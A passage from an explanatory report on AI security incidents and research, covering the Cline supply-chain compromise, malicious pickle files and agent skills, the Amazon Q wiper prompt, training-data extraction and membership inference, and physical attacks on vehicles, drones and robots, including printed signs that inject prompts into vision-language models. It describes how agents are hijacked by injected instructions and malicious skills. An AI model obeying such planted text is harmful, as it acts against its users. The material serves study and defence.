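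Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times, without success. On 9 February Khan published the details, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its tokens, but according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page they used to check their work did not show it. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all of them.

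At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction, added to one file, to install OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times.

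The public AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1680* and includes a report that the program had around 90,000 downloads a week. At that rate, eight hours would bring

(90,000 ÷ 168 hours) × 8 hours ≈ 4,300 downloads

which suggests that the altered version simply received Cline's normal traffic. Some of those downloads probably went to automated build servers, so the number of people affected may be well below 4,000.

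OpenClaw is legitimate software. Cline found no evidence that the incident had exposed user data, and the security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Likhith, who works for the security company StepSecurity, considers the choice of OpenClaw more dangerous than that rating suggests. OpenClaw runs in the background and can run commands and read files, so anyone who gained control of a copy would have lasting access to the computer. Likhith also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the altered release requested the latest version, which should already have included the fix.

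Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that someone with the marketplace tokens could have sent malicious code to every programmer whose Cline extension updated automatically. Cline replaced those tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised releases of the extension.

Nobody has established how the intruder got the npm token. Snyk treats it as settled that the intruder exploited the bot, while Khan calls this only the most obvious route. The evidence for tampering with the cache is stronger, because several nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. If the intruder got in through the bot, the people who received OpenClaw were third parties, because they had installed a different program from the same company and many may never have known the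 bot existed.

### Model files that run code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but its file format can allow an attacker's program to run when the model is loaded. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding an object along with its data. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that Python carries out these instructions one by one when it loads the file. Some import a function from an installed library, and others call that function with values stored in the file.

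An ordinary model file uses such instructions to rebuild the model's layers. An attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands, then call it with a command of their choice. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone has asked it a question. Unlike a backdoor learned from poisoned data, this attack doesn't require changing the model's weights. Formats such as Safetensors avoid the problem by storing the weights without any instructions to carry out.

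Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of the popular repositories they examined in March 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference suggests that developers of new models use pickle less, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier sample included old repositories, many of which keep their original files after adding a safer version.

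Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and others were still turning up a year later, according to Smith and Ingram. Kellas and colleagues report that hidden code in such model files has stolen credentials and given attackers remote control of computers. These counts do not measure how many people loaded the files.

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files for suspicious instructions. Qin and colleagues found scan results for 8,859 popular files, of which the site had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless in their own comparison of scanners. Since about a third of the files carry a "caution" label, users may well learn to ignore it. Scanners can also miss real attacks, for example by failing to unpack a compressed file that PyTorch would open. Qin and colleagues' own scanner caught all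 92 malicious files in a test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, but they built the test themselves, partly from an attack they had discovered.

A safe format doesn't help if attackers can persuade users to run a program. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that, like the fake chatbot downloads, used an AI model as bait. It copied the description of an OpenAI model and told users to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fitted two computer-generated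 patterns.

### Skills and tool servers

An attacker can use a skill to cause harm through its written instructions, which the agent may follow, or through its scripts, which the agent can run with the user's permissions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill described as a calculator whose script secretly gave the attacker control of the computer.

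Some malicious skills corrupt the agent's advice without stealing anything. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, had failed to block. One, called money-radar, claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever someone used it, the skill instructed the agent to download a list of about 60 products from an outside website and always use the referral links on that list. A user who asked for the cheapest way to send money home could therefore get the option that paid the skill's publisher the most. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill, and a virus scanner would be unlikely to flag a list of banks.

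Tool servers raise a similar problem. Their code often runs on someone else's computer, so the user can't inspect it, and the operator can change it after the user has approved the connection.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other directories in January 2026. Automatic checks flagged 4,287, which the researchers ran in isolated test environments with fake passwords as bait. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total, and the directories removed them all. The security company Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42, estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks after the platform's release were malicious.

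Much of this hundredfold difference may come from where and when the researchers looked, because a few attackers publish most malicious skills. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the cases Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) likewise traced 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. Methods also matter, because Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds and would have missed a skill that waited longer before doing harm.

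In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Rivera, Appel and Paz compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skills. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three, so the choice of scanner could greatly change both the estimate of how many skills are unsafe and the list of skills that a marketplace blocks.

A skill can also become malicious after users have installed it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that stole credentials. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, though not every download necessarily led to a theft.

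### Tampered coding assistants

In July 2025 an intruder altered the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A token in the extension's build process had more access than it needed, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the build process included that code in official version 1.84.0.

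The malicious code in the Amazon Q extension for VS Code was meant to start the assistant with the attacker's prompt. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the prompt contained instructions to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. A programming error stopped the code from running, and AWS says it changed nothing in customers' systems. The extension had more than 964,000 installs, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), but only users of version 1.84.0 received the code.

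The Amazon Q compromise is a clearer case of using an assistant to harm its users than the Cline compromise. The code in Amazon Q would have used the assistant to delete users' files, while the altered Cline release left the assistant's own program unchanged and installed other software alongside it.

Attackers can also tamper with an assistant after its developer releases it. On 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor's marketplace offered altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that copies from Anthropic's official channels were unaffected. The altered extension collected information about the computer and tried to open a tunnel for remote access, according to Arghire's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Even strong protection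 of Anthropic's own releases would not have helped someone who updated through Cursor that day.

### Ordinary flaws in hosting and account software

Sometimes the software around the model already has a flaw that an attacker can exploit without tampering with anything. Cline's command-line program used a package called kanban, which ran a small server on the programmer's computer. This server did not check which website was connecting to it, although such checks are standard in web programming. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*, any site the programmer visited could read the agent's chat messages and insert prompts into its input, which could lead to the attacker running commands on the computer. The model could have worked as intended throughout, because the prompts arrived where the user's own requests normally would.

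An ordinary software flaw in Amazon Q allowed commands hidden in a project's configuration files to run automatically when a user opened the project and agreed to trust it, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reports that an attacker could have used this to steal the programmer's cloud credentials. *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reports a flaw in account software that let attackers take over another person's ChatGPT session.

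### Defences, and where they would have stopped the Cline attack

The table follows the chain that Khan described and assumes that the intruder used it.

| Step in the Cline chain | What would have broken it |
|---|---|
| An issue title gets Claude to install a package | Isolation: a bot that cannot run commands |
| The package's script plants altered files in the shared cache | Isolation: a release job that loads nothing from a shared cache |
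| The nightly job exposes tokens that can publish ordinary releases | Isolation: separate publishing accounts for test versions |
| The stolen npm token still works on 17 February | Short-lived credentials, or proper revocation of the old token |
| Users install version 2.3.0 | Signed releases, if the installer rejects unsigned ones |

Isolation would have stopped the attack earliest. A bot that sorts bug reports can do most of its job by reading files and posting replies, and Cline now says any future bot will be unable to run commands. Cline's release jobs also no longer use the shared cache, which makes them slightly slower. A company can isolate skills and downloaded models too, by running them in an environment with no passwords and no access to the rest of the company's network.

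Short-lived credentials replace a permanent token with one that the registry issues for a single release and that soon expires. A short-lived token stolen in early February would have been useless on the 17th. Likhith says Cline's earlier releases already used this method, but the old permanent token still worked and let the intruder bypass it, as Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also notes. Cline has since stopped using permanent npm tokens. But short-lived credentials might not stop an intruder whose code is running inside the release job, because that code could publish a release before the credential expires. The system that issues the credentials can also have flaws. Adebayo (2026) describes one in npm's system in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*.

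A signed release carries cryptographic proof of its origin, and npm can also record which source code and build job produced a package. Version 2.3.0 had no such record, although earlier versions did. StepSecurity's monitoring system detected this 14 minutes after publication, but people kept downloading the package for nearly eight hours because their installers did not require a record. A valid record doesn't prove that the code is safe. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious package that had one. Signing would not have stopped the altered Amazon Q release, since AWS's own build process produced it.

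Safe file formats prevent the pickle attack, but they would not have affected any step of the Cline chain, which involved no model file. For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch now defaults to a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. But Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4%) contained a model this loader could not load, and some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will work.

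Users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install a new release. StepSecurity sells a tool that by default blocks npm packages less than two days old, because it says most such attacks are discovered within 24 hours. A two-day wait would have blocked the altered Cline release, and the same rule for editor extensions would have blocked the tampered Claude Code extension. A two-day wait probably would not have blocked Amazon Q 1.84.0, which SC Media dates to 17 July, six days before AWS published its warning. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if someone else examines the new release in the meantime.

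## Private data drawn out of a model

A model can reveal private information even when nobody has tampered with it or the software around it. Suppose a hospital trains a model on letters about its patients and lets outside researchers use it. The model answers their questions correctly, but one researcher works out from its answers that a neighbour was a patient. The neighbour never used the model and will probably never learn of the leak.

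Kiribuchi and colleagues list six attacks that reveal what a model learned. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a letter, and finds out whether it was in the training data. Training-data extraction gets the model to reproduce text it learned from. Model inversion reconstructs what a typical example of some category looks like. The others include attribute inference, which fills in a missing detail about someone the attacker already knows something about, and property inference, which estimates facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients from one ethnic group. By contrast, an assistant tricked into sending files, or a flaw that opens another user's session, exposes data stored outside the model.

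### Membership inference

Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, so the loss tends to be lower on those examples than on similar ones the model has never seen. The simplest test uses this difference:

flag (x, y) as a member if ℓ(f(x), y) < τ

Vassilev and colleagues describe a version in which the threshold τ is the average loss on the training examples. A language model's loss on a record is low when it gives each token a high probability. Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a model was trained only on records of patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

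Suppose an attacker has letters about 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the training data. The test catches 50% of the members and wrongly flags 1% of the non-members:

1,000 × 0.50 = 500 true alarms

99,000 × 0.01 = 990 false alarms

Only about a third of the 1,490 people flagged are members. The test still classifies 98.5% of the 100,000 people correctly, but a test that flagged nobody would classify 99% correctly. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how useful the attack is. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1% and the test still caught half the members, it would raise only 99 false alarms, and about five in six of the people flagged would be members.

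The loss test produces many false alarms because some records are easy to predict. A letter full of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Stronger attacks correct for this by training many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models are easier targets than pre-trained ones, because developers train them on far less data and often go through it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that tests whether a text was in the fine-tuning data without training any reference models. It uses only the positions in the text where the fine-tuned model's first guess for the next token is wrong. At each one, it compares the log-probability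 of the correct token with the value from the original model, before fine-tuning. It then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data, because training pushes the correct token up most strongly where the model had given it a low probability.

Ilić and colleagues tested the attack on models fine-tuned on news articles. The table applies their results at a 0.1% false-positive rate to the 100,000 people in the hospital example.

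| Model | Weights trained | Members caught, of 1,000 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | All | 331 | 99 | 77% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | A small added set (LoRA) | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | All | 981 | 99 | 91% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | A small added set (LoRA) | 43 | 99 | 30% |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. It greatly reduced the leak, although the team tried only one LoRA setting. The attacker needs the fine-tuned model's probability for every token, so the attack does not work on a service that returns only text. The attacker also needs the original model or a public one of similar design.

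### The dispute over pre-trained models

Whether a record was in the training data is harder to detect for large pre-trained models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a larger model trained with fewer passes over more data overfits less to any single record.

Several studies nevertheless reported success, with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But these studies took their non-members from text published after the model's training data ended, so an attack could do well just by distinguishing old text from new, for instance by detecting recent names. When researchers removed this difference in dates, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

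Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether stronger attacks would do better. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in each main attack. On models trained for one pass over their data, with the usual amount of data for their size, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable.

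In one test, half the candidates were members, and 713 of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked highest were members. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, as in the hospital example, only 2.4% of the texts the attack flagged would have been members. So membership inference works on pre-trained models, but an outsider would have to train many reference models and would still get mostly false alarms. The experiments tested models with up to a billion parameters, so they don't show how well a strong attack would work on the largest commercial models.

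### Getting a model to recite its training data

Detecting that a text was in the training data is much easier than getting the model to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the texts among those 1,000 that had been in the training data. Even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Extraction works better on text the model has memorised. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 could reproduce passages of its training data word for word. According to Ilić and colleagues, such attacks generate many texts and then use a membership test to pick out the ones that came from the training data. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words, because a match that long is very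 unlikely to be a coincidence. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

Commercial models still reproduced long passages of books in 2025. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue, and then kept asking for more. They used only the access any paying customer has, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

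| Model | Jailbreak needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. As a check, the team tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and the attack failed on every model.

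Extracting books harms authors and publishers. The results are weaker evidence about private letters, because a famous novel appears online many times and a letter may appear only once. But private material can also be duplicated. The Pile, the text collection used in the medical poisoning study, contains several copies of the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses 10,000 of these emails to test extraction.

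An attacker who pays to fine-tune a commercial model can sometimes recover text that the ordinary version would refuse to output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books this way. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid. The study counted matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the target passages. A capable model could produce many such matches without having memorised the book.

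Cooper has a stake in the argument, having co-written the studies by Ahmed and Hayes, which use stricter measures. But the study's own figures support the objection. After fine-tuning on invented stories, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the study described as "near-zero extraction". The study lacks a test of the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, which would show how high the score goes without memorisation. Cooper accepts that the study also recovered some long passages, including one of about 460 words, which chance cannot explain.

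### Model inversion

Attackers can also get information from models that produce no text. In model inversion, the attacker chooses a category y and searches for the input that the model assigns to it most confidently:

x* = argmin over x of ℓ(f(x), y)

With access to the gradient, the attacker can take the same kind of small steps as in an evasion attack, but in the direction that lowers the loss for y. If y is one person in a face-recognition system, x* may resemble that person's face. Vassilev and colleagues note that the result is similar to the training images but not a copy of any of them. The search can also end on an image that looks nothing like a face, because an ordinary network assigns high confidence to a wide range of images for each category.

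Other attacks reconstruct actual training examples but require much more access. One works only if the attacker already has every training record except the one being reconstructed, and another works only if the attacker has the model's weights.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let A be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

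Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. To achieve this, developers usually limit how much each example can change the weights in a training step, then add random noise to the combined change.

The formula also limits membership inference. An attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can catch at most e^ε × 1% of members, plus δ. With ε = 2, that is 7.4%, so the attacker in the hospital example would get at most 74 true alarms alongside 990 false ones. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the limit is far above 100% and rules out nothing. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 data. Real attacks often achieve less than the formula allows, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend also measuring the leak, for example by planting artificial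 records in the training data and checking whether they come out.

Google used differential privacy, with ε = 2, throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text. But the guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If a sequence appeared seven times, the maximum number of times the developers sampled any document, ε for all the copies together would be 14. The guarantee would then allow the copies to make an output roughly e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, times more likely. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that the test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.

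VaultGemma's privacy protection made it much less capable. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8%. Part of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training. Google's team says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy makes a model less accurate even when it is used only for fine-tuning. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on new Wikipedia articles, had it write articles on the same topics, and checked its claims automatically. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% under differential privacy at ε = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles,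 scored 32.9%, so the stricter setting removed the benefit of fine-tuning. A hospital that protects its patients' data this way could give its doctors a model that makes more false statements.

Removing duplicates from the training data is simpler and adds no noise. Each extra copy of a passage makes the model more likely to memorise it, much as another pass over the data would. Hayes and colleagues trained one model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it. Their attack's AUC was 0.620 against the first and 0.744 against the second. But removing duplicates offers no guarantee, and it can miss copies that differ by a few words. It also doesn't protect a small fine-tuning dataset well. In one of Ilić and colleagues' tests, their attack identified 54.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate after one pass, and 90.2% after three.

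### Model theft

An attacker can also steal the model itself by querying it. For example, the linear detector described earlier computes its score as a weighted sum of 10,000 features. If it returns the exact score, the attacker can send an input in which every feature but one is zero and calculate that feature's weight from the score. Repeating this for each feature takes 10,000 queries and gives the attacker a perfect copy.

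Deep networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible and that building even a functionally equivalent model takes too much computation to be practical. Attackers can still train an approximate copy on the target's answers, or in some cases recover weights from physical traces such as a chip's electromagnetic signals. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it protects the training records and not the model. Limiting queries helps, but a determined attacker with enough resources can get around the limits.

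Stealing a model harms its owner first, but it may later harm others if the thief uses the copy to prepare further attacks, much as researchers used a stand-in model to evade Kaspersky's malware detector.

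## Attacks on vehicles, drones and robots

When an AI system controls a moving machine, an attack on it can injure people directly. The software in such a machine usually works in four stages:

sensors → perception → planning → movement

An attacker can interfere with a self-driving car at any stage of the cycle that controls it. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings, and perception software uses the measurements to detect objects, such as a cyclist 12 metres ahead. Planning software chooses what the car should do, and control software works the brakes and steering. The sensors then measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

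| Stage | What the attacker does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Fires a laser at a sensor, tapes over a lens or plays ultrasound at a microphone | The machine works from false measurements |
| Perception | Puts stickers on a road sign or a pattern on an umbrella | The machine misjudges what an object is or where it is |
| Planning | Puts up a printed sign with an instruction | The machine follows a stranger's order |
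| Movement | Breaks into the robot's software | The attacker steers the robot |

An error at one stage does not always cause an accident. *ReasonBreak* (2026) fed corrupted text to driving models that reason in words and tested them in a simulator. Some cars collided or left the road, but in other runs the car's changed path happened to avoid a failure that would otherwise have occurred. Researchers therefore learn most from closed-loop tests, in which the machine moves and its sensors pick up the consequences.

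There appears to be no public record of an injury caused by a deliberate attack on a machine's perception. The attacks described here are all researchers' demonstrations. The lack of recorded injuries is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker could remove a sticker before anyone investigated, and the crash might then be mistaken for an ordinary malfunction.

### Stickers on road signs

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few black and white stickers could make an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. They had full access to the model and calculated the stickers in much the same way as a digital adversarial example. But a car's distance and angle to a sign change as it approaches, so they had to find one pattern that worked across many views.

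Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such stickers work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling US brands and chose three published attacks, including one by Eykholt's group. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they calculated the stickers using two public AI models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

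One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, giving five functions to attack. With three attacks and two public models, that made 30 combinations. The team ran each three times on the roof of a car park, driving at 5 miles per hour.

The stickers failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which were against the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers.

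Success on research models was a poor guide to success on the cars. The attack from Eykholt's group had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original tests, yet one version of it fooled a production car in all three runs. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars. (Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks from their descriptions, which may account for some of the difference.)

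### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

The way the cars store signs may partly explain this. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, then hid the sign for up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, because they kept it in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took.

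To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. To plant a fake sign, it has to work only once. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances are

hiding: pⁿ

faking: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If there are 20 such moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each one has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of succeeding overall. An attack with only a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding overall.

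A faster car has fewer moments in which to store a sign. If it needs one second to store a sign and can first detect it from 50 metres away, it has about 22 such moments at 5 miles per hour but fewer than four at 30. Wang and colleagues consider two to five realistic in normal driving. With four, the same hiding attack would succeed 66% of the time and the same faking attack 34%. The slow rooftop test may therefore have made the cars look safer against hidden signs than they would be in traffic. The percentages are rough estimates because successive camera images are not independent.

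Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks, because the car that did not store signs resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled did store them.

Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on research models to account for this memory. For attackers with full access to the model, the success rate of the Eykholt group's hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. Another team's methods had recalculated success rates of 45.1% for hiding a stop sign and 87.6% for faking one. A fake stop sign on a fast road could make a car brake without warning, but the tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs.

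### False distances

Many self-driving cars measure distance with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

When a reflection reaches a lidar sensor 100 nanoseconds after the sensor emits a pulse, the sensor registers an object 15 metres away. An attacker who fires a laser into the sensor at the right moment can add points where there is no object, or shift the apparent position of a real one.

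Attackers can also disrupt LiDAR without a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) studied mirrors, which can redirect a pulse so that it returns late or not at all. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a mirror-like sheet on the road. It produced a gap in the LiDAR data that resembled the shadow behind a solid object, and the detector reported a car there. They tested the attack from 1 to 14 metres away and built a defence that they report was fully successful. Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) summarises a method that uses electromagnetic interference to disturb the sensor's circuits.

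At the USENIX VehicleSec conference in August 2026, researchers from Munich presented an attack in which the attacker puts special tape over a car's LiDAR sensor or camera. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the car, but that both sensors are exposed and owners rarely check them. Laskov gives no success rates. A parked car would be the easiest target, and a quick inspection before each trip might be enough to find the tape.

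Other machines estimate distance with stereo vision, which compares the images from two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one does:

distance = F × B ÷ s

Here F is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras, and s is the object's shift in pixels. With F = 1,000 and B = 0.2 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means a distance of 10 metres. To find the shift, the software looks for the same detail in both images. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 25 pixels matches just as well as one of 20, and the software may calculate a distance of 8 metres.

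University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a self-driving system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger automatic braking, which could endanger anyone driving behind. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says such errors can also happen without an attacker, since fences and other everyday objects have repeating patterns.

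Some striped patches fail to fool the model. In one test in *DepthVanish* (2025), the model estimated that a small patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7.1 metres from the cameras, when it was actually 7 metres away. The study found that small patches need a more carefully structured pattern. The Florida team also reports success with small patterns, provided the attacker places them well.

### An umbrella that draws drones closer

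Some drones follow a person automatically. Police use them to track suspects, and a stalker could use one to follow a victim. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) designed a patterned umbrella that draws such a drone towards the person holding it.

The drone's software draws a box around the person and keeps the box the same size, because a shrinking box normally means the person is moving away. The pattern makes the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead. The drone then approaches until the smaller box has grown to the original size:

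new distance = r × original distance

where r is the size of the false box relative to the true one. If r is 0.5, a drone that started at 10 metres stops at 5. To make it crash, the attacker needs r to keep falling as the drone approaches, so the team nested smaller patterns inside larger ones.

In tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the tracking model, the simple pattern never brought a drone within half a metre of the umbrella. The nested pattern did so every time, on both models tested, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone and moved it according to the size of the tracking model's bounding box. The team also reports a 100% success rate for bringing drones within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this figure means less because some trials started inside that range.

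Evidence from commercial products is more convincing. Xie and colleagues tested the umbrella on a DJI Mini 4 Pro, a DJI Neo and a HoverAir X1 without knowing how the drones' tracking software worked, and captured or crashed the drones in their demonstrations. In one flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro moved forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5 metres per second towards the attacker.

### Printed signs that give orders

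Some newer robots send camera images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, such as "stop" or "turn left". A printed sign can therefore work as an indirect prompt injection.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, developed a method for designing such signs. They tested it on a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing, a self-driving car, a drone searching for a police car, and a small robotic vehicle. The attacker looks for the sign z that works on as many images as possible:

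maximise over z: the number of images i for which f(p, Iᵢ with z) = yᵢ

Here f is the model, p is the developer's prompt, Iᵢ is an image of the scene, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. There are too many possible signs to try them all, so the search has two parts. In one, a second language model generates short phrases, is given feedback on which ones worked on sample images, and generates more until it has a list of about ten. In the other, a program chooses a phrase and the sign's colours together by trying random combinations, keeping the best and concentrating on similar ones.

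The signs' wording mattered more than their colour. When GPT-4o chose the landing roof, signs with badly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, while signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on the driving system, so bystanders might not understand them.

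The attacker needs query access to the model, pictures of similar scenes, and knowledge of the robot's task and the developer's prompt, but not the model's weights. Burbano and colleagues argue that companies often disclose such prompts in product documents or leak them by accident. An attacker without the prompt would probably do worse.

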